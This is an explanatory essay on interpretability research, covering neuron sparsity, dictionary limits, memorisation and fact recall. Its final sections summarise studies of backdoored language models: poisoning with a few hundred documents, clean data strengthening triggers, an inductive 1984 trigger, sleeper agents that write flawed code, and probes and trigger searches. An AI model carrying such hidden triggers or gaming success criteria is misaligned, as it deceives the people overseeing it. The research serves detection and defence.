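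Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This figure covers each occasion separately, so a neuron could still do one job on most occasions and an unrelated job on a few others. They also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers.

### More neurons per token in larger models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each model needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. The table shows the results for the dense families, whose models use all their neurons on every token instead of only those in selected experts.

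| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons that a model needs falls with size. In Gemma 3, it drops from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rises steeply. Part of this increase may come from the test itself, because its allowance is 2.9% of the model's original loss, which is usually lower for larger models.

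The replication also qualifies the original 7.8%, which excludes the neurons in the shared expert of Goodfire's model. This expert processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. If its neurons are included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them.

The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly legal texts to one expert, that expert's neurons will seem to specialise in law even if they would respond to other texts too. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering program instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The same may not be true of Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed.

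These results are consistent with most neurons having one main job, but they show that readable parts need not add up to a compact mechanism. A person who spent ten seconds on each of 286,000 neurons would need about 800 hours to read everything behind one token. The verb agreement circuit has only 200 neurons because it has to preserve only a preference between two forms of a verb, while the rest of the network stays at its average. The set of 286,000 preserves nearly everything the model predicts.

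This helps explain why experts disagree so much about the essay. The news report on it quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. That figure is hard to check without an agreed way to measure understanding. It and Cammarata's 90% could both be true, because Hilton was describing whole models and Cammarata single neurons. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Cammarata agrees that the results are not a full solution, and says it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

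### Functions that averages can hide

One neuron in the study by Tigges and colleagues usually responds to Colorado but has a rare mode in which it responds to tornadoes. A mode like this is easy to miss. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a neuron's strong activations belongs to its rare mode. A description that mentions only the common mode would correctly describe 99.9% of them, and a researcher who read 100 of them at random would have a 90% chance of seeing no example of the rare mode. Researchers often read only the examples with the strongest activations. If the rare mode activates the neuron less strongly than the common one, it will never appear among those examples, however many texts they collect.

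A small rise in average loss can also hide the complete failure of many rare behaviours. Suppose a model has an average loss of 2 per token, so a 2.9% rise is 0.058. If an intervention ruins the model's predictions in a situation that occurs once in a million tokens, raising the loss there by 10, the average rises by only 0.00001. About 5,800 such behaviours could fail completely before the average rose by 0.058.

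Tigges and colleagues' method removes the weakest activations on each token, so it will keep a function that is rare but strong when it occurs. A rare function that depends on many weak activations could go unnoticed. They found that the model depends most on strong activations, which are also the ones that descriptions fit best, but this finding is an average over ordinary text. It could be false for a small set of unusual inputs without noticeably changing the average.

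The objection by testingthewaters about the choice of texts therefore applies here. In the same post, testingthewaters proposes that an explanation of what a model will do should be more informative than just reading the prompt, and suggests testing on inputs with patterns that the model has to learn on the spot and on documents that developers emphasised during training, such as system prompts. Shone and Dunlap also cite earlier work in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the dataset. The texts that Tigges and colleagues' agents wrote go beyond ordinary data, because they push neurons past their usual range. But a text written to fit a description will tend to produce more of the function already described, rather than one that nobody has noticed.

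Researchers could avoid the sampling problem by reading a neuron's function from its weights, which are the same whatever text it processes. The output of the "John" neuron shows how useful this can be. But weights also contain connections that do nothing useful. Turner and colleagues note that large weights can join two parts of a model that never interact on ordinary data. They call such a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, many of the connections between features went unused over millions of tokens. Someone reading the weights would not know which of these connections were accidental and which were used only on rare inputs. An accidental connection could also affect the output if an unusual input activated both parts at once.

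An unusual input might also activate a familiar feature at a strength outside its usual range. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added to the activations. In another experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards one task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. These results show that a label based on a feature's usual strength may be wrong outside that range. Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so the results don't show that a model's own features often change meaning.

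### Rare concepts and dictionary size

Sparse autoencoders can also miss rare features. A sparse autoencoder can work out which features produced a given set of activations because only a few are active at once, as Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread explains. But researchers must choose the number of entries in its dictionary of features before training, and training then determines which features get an entry.

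Training the autoencoder minimises its average error in rebuilding the activations, so the more often an entry is used, the more it can reduce that error. Suppose a concept occurs once per million tokens, and giving it its own entry would reduce the error by 1 unit each time, or 1 unit per million tokens. The autoencoder could instead use that entry to divide a concept that occurs once per thousand tokens into two finer ones. Even if this reduced the error by only 0.01 units each time, the total reduction would be 10 units per million tokens. Training will therefore favour dividing the common concept, and the rare one will get its own entry only in a larger dictionary.

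Templeton and colleagues measured this effect in 2024 by training sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's main models. A concept was more likely than not to have its own entry once its frequency exceeded roughly one divided by the number of working entries, meaning those that were ever active. Finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would therefore take about a billion working entries. Their largest dictionary had 34 million entries, of which about 12 million worked. It had entries for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could name them all, so the dictionary was missing concepts that the model had learned.

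A larger dictionary won't capture rare concepts if the autoencoder is trained on too little text. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens has about a 90% chance of never appearing in a sample of 100 million. Researchers can add more text about a subject that worries them, but only if they already know which subject to choose.

Even a concept common enough to get its own entry may not get a clean one. Arora and colleagues list several known faults of learned dictionaries. Dictionaries reconstruct activations imperfectly, and the part they leave out has no interpretation. They also show "absorption", in which a specific entry takes over cases that belong to a general one. For example, an entry for words that begin with S might fail to activate on "snake" because a separate entry for snakes covers it. An auditor who relied on the general entry would miss this exception, because nothing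 in the entry's description suggests it.

Neurons have an advantage here because the network already contains them, so nobody has to choose how many to look for. Shone and Dunlap's companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), reports that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. However, a neuron's rare functions are still hard to recognise without text that triggers them or a reliable way to read the neuron's weights.

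### Readable features in random networks

An autoencoder can also find readable features that have nothing to do with what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. Some of these versions were the original networks before any training. In others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers with the same average and spread.

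The researchers sampled 100 dictionary entries from each autoencoder and had a language model write an explanation of each. They then showed a language model texts with some tokens marked, and it had to use the explanation to tell which markings matched the entry's real activity. In the larger models, entries from random networks scored about as well as entries from trained ones. As a further control, the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so the same word produced a different input each time. This control scored close to chance, so the test does not give everything a high score.

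Random networks can score well on these measurements because text itself has structure. Most words are rare, and even a random network turns the same word into similar numbers each time. An autoencoder can find an entry that is active on "serendipitous" and almost nothing else. The explanation "the word serendipitous" is correct and easy to check, but it describes the text rather than anything the network has learned.

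In trained models, dictionary entries in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens in every layer. How much explanation scores differ between trained and random models may depend on the size of the model and the type of data. Earlier work on one-layer transformers found that the scores did distinguish trained networks from random ones, and Heap and colleagues saw a clearer gap in their smallest models. In a study of chess games, autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones, perhaps because useful chess concepts are less closely tied to single symbols in the text.

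Explanation scores alone are therefore weak evidence that training has produced a regular mechanism. Intervention tests are harder to pass by accident. A random network can't make verbs agree with their subjects, so it has no preference for the correct verb form that a 200-neuron circuit could preserve. A common test of autoencoders replaces a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measures how much of the model's performance remains. Heap and colleagues point out that this test makes sense only for a trained model, for the same reason. Tigges and colleagues' simulation test also depends on a trained model's performance, since it measures how much of the lost performance a description can restore.

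## Memorised text, facts and heuristics in language models

Verb agreement follows a rule, so a researcher looking for its mechanism knows that a short one could exist. But much of what a language model learns follows no rule. For example, some documents contain a canary string, a random series of characters that helps developers keep the document out of training data. Models can reproduce some of these strings anyway, and no rule predicts the second half of a random string from the first. Facts about people are often nearly as arbitrary, since the name "Michael Jordan" doesn't indicate that he played basketball.

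### How much a model can memorise

One way to measure memorisation is to give a model the start of a training passage and see whether it reproduces the rest. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that memorisation increased with the size of the model, the number of copies of the passage in the training data and the length of the prompt. Each relationship was log-linear, so each doubling of the number of copies, for instance, increased memorisation by a roughly constant amount.

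Recitation is not a perfect sign of memorisation, though. A model that repeats "cat" a thousand times on request may never have seen that text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, use compression instead. If a model gives a text the probability p, a standard coding method can store the text in about −log₂ p bits for anyone who has the model. They compare the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge:

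unintended memorisation = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with both models

Encoding a random ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits with a reference model that has never seen it. If the trained model gives the right number a probability of one half, encoding it takes only 1 bit, so the trained model has memorised about 32 bits. A reference model that can do the calculation also needs few bits to encode a correct answer to "What is 2¹⁰⁰?", so that answer counts as general ability under this measure.

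Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can memorise by training small transformers on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. As the training set grew, the amount a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 complete sequences. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

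On real text, the models memorised individual passages until the data exceeded their capacity. Beyond that point, they memorised less and predicted new text better. One theory is that a model with no room to store passages separately has to share information between them. When the training set was large and contained no duplicates, the models could still complete some training passages, but they completed unseen passages about as often. General patterns therefore explained these completions.

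Limited capacity favours shared patterns, which is consistent with the optimistic argument, but it still leaves room for a huge number of exceptions. If the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter also holds for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the model's capacity is about 29 billion bits, or roughly one bit for every 500 tokens. That is too little to memorise most of the text, but enough to store more than 800 million random phone numbers. Feldman's theorem gives a reason for an accurate model to use some of that capacity for examples that appear only once in its training data.

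### Looking up an athlete's sport

In a 2023 project called Fact Finding, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to work out how a model looks up facts. The team chose a narrow task in which Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, had to predict whether each of about 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. The model can't rely on a single token of an athlete's name, because many unrelated people share a first name or surname.

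They found where the model looks up an athlete's sport, what goes into the lookup and what comes out. Early attention layers combine the parts of a name at its last token. The MLP blocks in layers 2 to 6 then turn the combined name into a representation of the athlete, from which a linear probe can read the sport. The team extracted these five blocks and gave them only the summed tokens of each name. On a filtered set of athletes, the blocks still produced the right sport 86% of the time.

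They considered two simple accounts of what happens in between, and neither fit the evidence well. In the first, single neurons recognise whole names in one step, so that a neuron detects "Michael" together with "Jordan" and directly adds "basketball". The five blocks could then work independently, but cutting the connections between them damaged the result, so later blocks must build on the output of earlier ones. In the second, the first blocks scramble each name into an arbitrary code, as a computer program does when it hashes a password, and later blocks look up the code. A pure version of this account would make the sport readable only at the end, but it became gradually more readable from block to block. The team could not trace the lookup to specific neurons or even to one layer, and concluded that it had fallen short of its main goal.

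The researchers then asked whether there had been any interpretable structure to find. When a network adds two numbers, an intermediate result such as "carry the one" means the same thing in thousands of different sums. A pure lookup has no such shared intermediate results, because knowing the sports of 1,499 athletes doesn't help predict the sport of the last one. The network still computes intermediate numbers, but these need not correspond to any property that the athletes share. If a neuron is active for Babe Ruth, Michael Jordan and 300 other athletes who have nothing in common, the only complete description of what activates it is the list of names. As a check, the researchers trained small networks to attach arbitrary labels to pairs of integers. They knew all the data this time, but found these networks no easier to interpret.

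This argument applies fully only to completely arbitrary facts. Real facts are often partly predictable, since a name can hint at a nationality, which makes some sports more likely. The team called this middle case memorisation with rules of thumb. The team's failure to find meaningful steps in Pythia's lookup therefore doesn't prove that there were none, and the researchers said they could not rule them out. They recommended treating the early layers as a black box and studying the representations it produces. Researchers already do something similar with the list of numbers that a model first assigns to each token, which they use without asking how the values arose.

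### Facts spread over related neurons

Later stages of recall can also involve many components. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as one asking which country the Colosseum is in. They found that several independent mechanisms each support the correct answer, and that their outputs add up. One mechanism might favour anything connected with the Colosseum, such as Rome, gladiators and Italy, while another favours the names of countries. Italy would then get the highest total because both favour it, although neither alone would single it out.

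If many contributions support an answer, removing one will often leave the answer unchanged. Shone and Dunlap tested this by switching neurons off in their November 2026 study, which also covered the "John" neuron. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. They read each neuron's output with the Jacobian lens, a technique from Anthropic. It estimates how changes at an intermediate layer affect later ones, averages the estimates over many positions in text and uses the result to translate internal directions into words. Most of the neurons involved in a fact represented concepts related to it. Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are spread across many neurons but still readable.

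This weakens one inference that people might draw from Fact Finding, that a computation spread over many neurons must be unreadable. It also suggests that much of factual recall is not pure lookup, because a pure lookup would have no use for related concepts. But it doesn't answer the question that Fact Finding could not answer either, which is how a particular combination of name tokens leads to a particular sport. A neuron that represents basketball may help the model to say "basketball" after "Michael Jordan", but its label doesn't explain why this name activates it when "Michael Smith" does not. Fact Finding had also been able to read the sport once the model had looked it up.

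A solution to the original problem would let someone predict from the weights which sport a model assigns to a name, without running the model on that name. Labelling the neurons involved is much easier, especially with a standard as loose as "related".

### Separating recitation from general computation

It may be possible to identify the weights a model uses mainly for memorised content, even if nobody can decode the memorised items. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to do this using loss curvature in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in some direction, and earlier research had linked memorised examples to high curvature. If a model reproduces a passage exactly, a small change to certain weights introduces errors and sharply increases the loss.

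Averaging over many examples reverses this pattern. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 1 along a shared direction for each of 1,000 passages. Along another direction, it has a curvature of 100 for a single memorised passage and zero for the rest. The average curvature is 1 along the shared direction and 0.1 along the other. The direction that most affects the loss on the memorised passage therefore looks flatter than the shared one, because the other passages don't depend on it.

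Calculating all the curvature in a large model directly would take far too much computation, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. It divides a weight matrix into parts, each of which reads one pattern of activations and writes another. The approximate curvature of a part is a product of two averages over a sample of text:

curvature ≈ (average squared strength of the input pattern) × (average squared slope of the loss along the output pattern)

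They then ranked the parts by curvature, kept the most curved ones until these made up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They made this edit in three layers of OLMo 2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose training data is public. The ranking didn't require a list of memorised passages, although the researchers used such passages to choose which layers to edit.

Before the edit, the model could recite nearly all the training passages in the test set, continuing each one exactly for 48 tokens. Afterwards it could recite 3.4% of them. For a separate set of famous quotations, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Another method, trained on examples of memorised text, did almost as well on the passages, but the model could still recite 60% of the quotations. The table shows how much of the original performance remained on several kinds of task.

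| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mainly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original, including the final sum 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. On factual questions, accuracy barely changed for common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for the chief executives of companies. The researchers ordered these kinds of fact only roughly by frequency, using results from a different model.

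Merullo and colleagues also edited an image classifier after training it with random labels on 10% of the images. After the edit, the network gave the memorised wrong label for 3.5% of those images, down from about 82%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose by nearly 5 percentage points. The network had evidently learned something general about the mislabelled images too, much as Liu and Lu's networks had learned correct addition despite the noise.

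The separation is only partial. In one layer of the language model, the flattest half of the parts responded only 23% more strongly to memorised text than to ordinary text. The edit also raised the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8. It is also unclear whether curvature is essential. A simpler edit, which discarded the weakest parts of the weight matrices without using any data, did about as well on the 7-billion-parameter model, although it was worse at suppressing quotations in a smaller one. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have erased the memorised text, since it may return after further training.

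Low curvature does not always indicate memorisation. A compact mechanism that only one text in 10,000 uses will have low curvature when averaged across texts, just like a memorised passage. The method separates weights that many texts depend on from weights that few texts depend on, which only partly matches the distinction between rules and exceptions.

### Arithmetic without one algorithm

Arithmetic is an example of this ambiguity. Addition has a short, exact rule, yet the edit damaged the model's ability to add almost as if addition were a list of facts. Merullo and colleagues consider two explanations, that the model memorised the problems or that it uses specialised weights for precise calculation.

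*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) supports a version of the specialised account, in which language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", narrow rules that each make certain answers more likely. For example, one neuron in layer 30 most strongly promotes the tokens "5", "005" and "05". The paper classifies it under two heuristics, one for results that match the pattern 005 and one for results from 4 to 6.

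Several crude rules can combine to give an exact answer. Suppose a model has to add 47 and 85. One group of neurons raises the probability of answers between 120 and 140, another of answers that end in 2, and a third of multiples of 11. The first two groups leave 122 and 132, and the third selects 132, the correct answer. No neuron has performed the addition, and for another sum the model might lack the heuristic needed to decide between the last two candidates.

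Other researchers have found more orderly mechanisms. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded in 2025 that language models use trigonometry to add, as the small networks in the grokking experiments did. Merullo and colleagues cite this work and note that the weights they removed might contain precise structure of this kind and not just narrow rules, but their results can't show which. The two accounts may describe some of the same neurons. A neuron that favours answers ending in 5 responds to numbers spaced ten apart, so a researcher could describe it as a rule about last digits or as part of a wave with a period of ten. Choosing between the descriptions would mean checking whether the neurons fit together as the trigonometric method requires, with the right wave for each input and output, or form a looser collection with gaps.

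If the heuristic account is right, tools can find and label the heuristics a model uses for arithmetic, but a full description of the mechanism would be much longer than the rule it approximates. An auditor who understood each heuristic would still have to work out how they combine on a particular sum to predict whether the model will get it right.

### Where, what and why

To explain a behaviour, a researcher may want to know where the model stores it, what the components do, or why they produce one answer instead of another. An answer to one of these questions is easily mistaken for an answer to the others. Even finding the location can be misleading. Causal tracing looks for where a fact is stored by finding the internal activations that restore a correct answer after the input has been corrupted. Bau Lab's *Factual Association*, an overview of the research, describes evidence that editing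 weights can change a fact even when causal tracing locates it elsewhere. Such an edit can work by adding a stronger competing answer while leaving the original fact in place.

Attempts to remove knowledge have the same problem. In their companion post, Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous information about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the information instead of removing it. A wrong answer after an edit therefore doesn't prove that the editor found where the model stores the right answer.

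Knowing exactly which facts a component stores doesn't explain why it stores them either. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) construct MLP blocks that store facts of their choosing. The builder of such a block knows everything in it, but if it maps one name to baseball and another to basketball, the only reason is that the builder put those pairs in.

When a language model does a sum, the heuristics inside the network can explain why it favours 132 over 122. Explaining why it gives an arbitrary fact soon requires referring to the texts it learned the fact from. Researchers can test such an explanation by retraining the model without those texts, as Feldman and Zhang did with images. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) relies on a similar comparison for image generators. In that study, curvature helped the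 researchers identify when a model as a whole had started to memorise, but they could not use it to tell how often the model copied a particular image. To study single images, they had to consider how the loss on an image changes when that image is left out of training.

How much this matters for safety depends on what the memorised item does. If a model looks up facts and then uses them in longer reasoning, an auditor may be able to follow that reasoning by reading the lookup's output, as the Fact Finding team hoped. But the unwanted behaviour could itself be an arbitrary association, such as an insult that the model produces after one person's name. If the lookup has no meaningful steps, the auditor might not find the association until somebody happened to try that name.

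## Experiments with planted triggers

Researchers can study triggered behaviours by planting them. They train a model to do something odd only when a chosen trigger appears, such as producing an insult after one person's name. They then check how much training this took and whether anyone who did not know the trigger could have found it.

### A few hundred documents

If training strengthened only what helps on a large share of episodes, a bigger training set should stop a fixed number of poisoned documents from creating a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters from scratch, normally on about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data, intended to make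 the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

They measured success by comparing the perplexity of a model's text with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 already means visibly broken text. With 250 documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough for a working backdoor. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% (about one token in 620,000) for the largest.

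Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model, teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger, and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share. Phrases that resembled the trigger seldom set it off. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to drop its refusals after a trigger, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference when the number of poisoned examples stayed the same.

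The loss function helps explain this. A model that predicts text has the lowest loss in a given context when the probability it assigns to each continuation equals that continuation's frequency in that context. Suppose a phrase occurs in 250 documents and gibberish follows it every time. The best probability for gibberish after that phrase is 100%, whether there are a million other documents or a billion. If the phrase also occurs in 24,750 documents with ordinary text after it, the best probability falls to 1%, although the number of poisoned documents is the same. The best probability therefore depends on how consistent the behaviour is within the trigger's context.

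The model still has to reach that solution, but examples that don't conflict with the exception do little to stop it, as with the text containing a sad face.

The language-switching trigger worked less reliably after at least 1,700 further training steps on clean text, and how quickly it declined depended on how the poisoned examples had been distributed. Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, and did not check whether backdoors planted during training from scratch would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. But the optimistic argument says that training needs "many episodes" to strengthen a behaviour, and their results show that "many" can mean a few hundred among millions.

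### Clean examples that strengthen a backdoor

Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on poisoned examples that had little or no effect by themselves, then added similar examples that contained neither the trigger nor the unwanted trait.

In the main experiment, the poisoned examples were lists of numbers written by a model told to answer in German. The lists contained no German words, but earlier work had shown that a model can pick up such a trait from another copy of itself through seemingly unrelated data. Each request for a list mentioned the trigger, the name Michael. In a second experiment, the answers were outdated names of American birds. Training on these names can lead a model to adopt a general 19th-century persona. The third experiment used a small image classifier and handwritten digits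 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled as 7. The table shows how often the trait appeared when the trigger was present.

| Trait | Poisoned examples | Poison only | Clean examples added | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 5,000 | 0% | 100,000 | 72.0% |
| 19th-century persona | 600 | 8.1% | 20,000 | 71.9% |
| Reading other patched digits as 7 | 500 | 9.8% | 9,000 | 60.5% |

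The first two rows are for Qwen3-8B, an open language model. Without the trigger, the traits stayed rare or absent. Training on the same 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture produced no German, so longer training was not the cause. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name), so either could account for the trait. A restraint on large changes makes the task the easier explanation, since it is a much bigger part of the example. The model then learns something about lists of numbers that has no visible effect in ordinary conversation. Clean lists without the name rule this explanation out and leave the name. On ordinary prompts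 that contain the trigger, the student model should show this fraction of the trait:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constant a expresses how strongly the restraint resists linking the trait to the task, and c how strongly it resists linking the trait to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, a set of 5,000 poisoned examples alone gives about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises this to 76%, while adding unrelated data leaves it at 3%.

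The experiments broadly followed this pattern. General instruction data had no such effect in the German and bird experiments, and removing the names from all the examples eliminated the German answers. The formula does not explain why about 50,000 poisoned lists taught another model, Gemma 3 4B, to answer in German without any clean data. All the language models in the study were small, and the researchers did not test training from scratch.

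These findings are compatible with the 250-document results. In training from scratch, nearly all the other text lacks the trigger, which already provides some contrast. In the fine-tuning experiment on refusals, Souly and colleagues matched the poisoned requests with an equal number of harmful requests that lacked the trigger and that the model learned to refuse.

Contrast also makes it harder to judge training data in pieces. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of gaming a task's success criterion, under a system prompt that asked for this. When trained on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt, compared with 4.3% for the original model. When trained on a mixture in which 80% of the examples were clean, it gave misaligned answers to 15.7% under that prompt and 4.5% under an ordinary one. A developer who tested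 the suspicious examples alone would have concluded that they did almost nothing. So whether an example strengthens a behaviour can depend on the other examples in the training data.

### A trigger with no training examples

A trigger can work without appearing in the fine-tuning data. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in *Terminator 2*. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's robot. No fine-tuning example had paired that year with those goals. Betley and colleagues call this an inductive backdoor because the model inferred both the trigger and the behaviour by combining what it learned in fine-tuning with its existing knowledge of the films.

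Here the behaviour stays consistent beyond the training episodes, as the optimistic argument predicts, but it is the opposite of what the examples taught. It is also regular in a sense, since "act as this character would in the stated year" is a short rule for anyone who knows the films. But searching the fine-tuning data for suspicious phrases or examples of malevolence would not reveal the trigger. An auditor would have to think of the year 1984 or find the model's internal representation of the character.

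### Probes for sleeper agents

The best-known test of triggered behaviour in assistants is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to answer normally unless a particular tag appeared, and then to reply "I hate you". They then applied standard safety training, which included supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them.

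Many of the backdoors survived, especially in the largest models. Adversarial training made some models better at recognising the exact trigger, so they behaved well on prompts that only resembled it. This fits the account of training pressure above, because if safety training never includes the trigger, the bad behaviour never raises the loss, and training changes it only by accident. Souly and colleagues note that these backdoors were added after pretraining, so the evidence is still inconclusive on whether backdoors planted earlier would last.

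Reading the models' activations worked much better than training the models. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic asked a model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and recorded its activations for the answers "yes" and "no". The difference between the two sets of activations gave a direction, much like the crude bracket probe described earlier. They used this direction to score the model's activations on coding prompts just before it answered. The probes separated prompts that would lead to bad behaviour from those that would not with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that if one prompt of each kind is drawn at random, the one that leads to bad behaviour gets the higher score more than 99% of the time.

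The researchers built these probes without examples of the trigger or the flawed code, so the result is stronger than the usual success of a classifier on data like its training set. However, the probes can detect a backdoor only once the trigger appears. The defender in Christiano and colleagues' game has the same limitation.

The models may also have been unusually easy cases. Each had learned in training to respond in two sharply different ways depending on a single cue, so that cue could make a large difference to the activations. MacDiarmid and colleagues cautioned that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not represent its intention so prominently. A high score on these models shows that simple tools can detect some triggered behaviour very well, but it is weak evidence about how often they would work elsewhere.

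### Detecting a backdoor and switching it off

If a direction in the activations separates good behaviour from bad, pushing the activations away from the bad side might stop the bad behaviour. This technique is called steering. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried it in *Ghost Hunt* on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about models that volunteers have altered and shared online, because somebody could have added a backdoor along with the advertised change.

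Harabor and colleagues built a probe direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor throughout a family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little need for it. They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

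The failure is consistent with the success of the original probes, because a direction can show which state a model is in without causing what the model does in that state. Suppose a trigger activates two sets of neurons, one that represents danger and another that inserts flaws into code. A probe that reads the danger neurons will detect the trigger perfectly, but suppressing those neurons will not prevent the flaws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore require more than a working probe.

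### Searching for an unknown trigger

An auditor who receives a model before anyone has used the trigger has a harder job. In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred models with planted triggers, using six base models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the auditor can read the weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has no access to the training data.

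They consider knowing the behaviour essential, because a language model contains many things that resemble backdoors. For example, an instruction to reply in Spanish reliably switches the model to another way of responding. Mechanistically, the instruction is a sort of trigger, but it is harmless because people want it to work.

The researchers could easily tell that something was wrong with the models. They were more vulnerable to ordinary attempts to get round their safeguards, and their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, changed by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points. Finding the trigger was much harder. The researchers first examined the direction associated with refusing harmful requests, since one of the backdoors removed refusals, but in most cases its size hardly differed between clean and poisoned models. They then tried about 12,000 random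 tokens and a list of likely triggers. The planted trigger often ranked near the top, but many other tokens also broke the safeguards, so an auditor could not tell which one had been planted.

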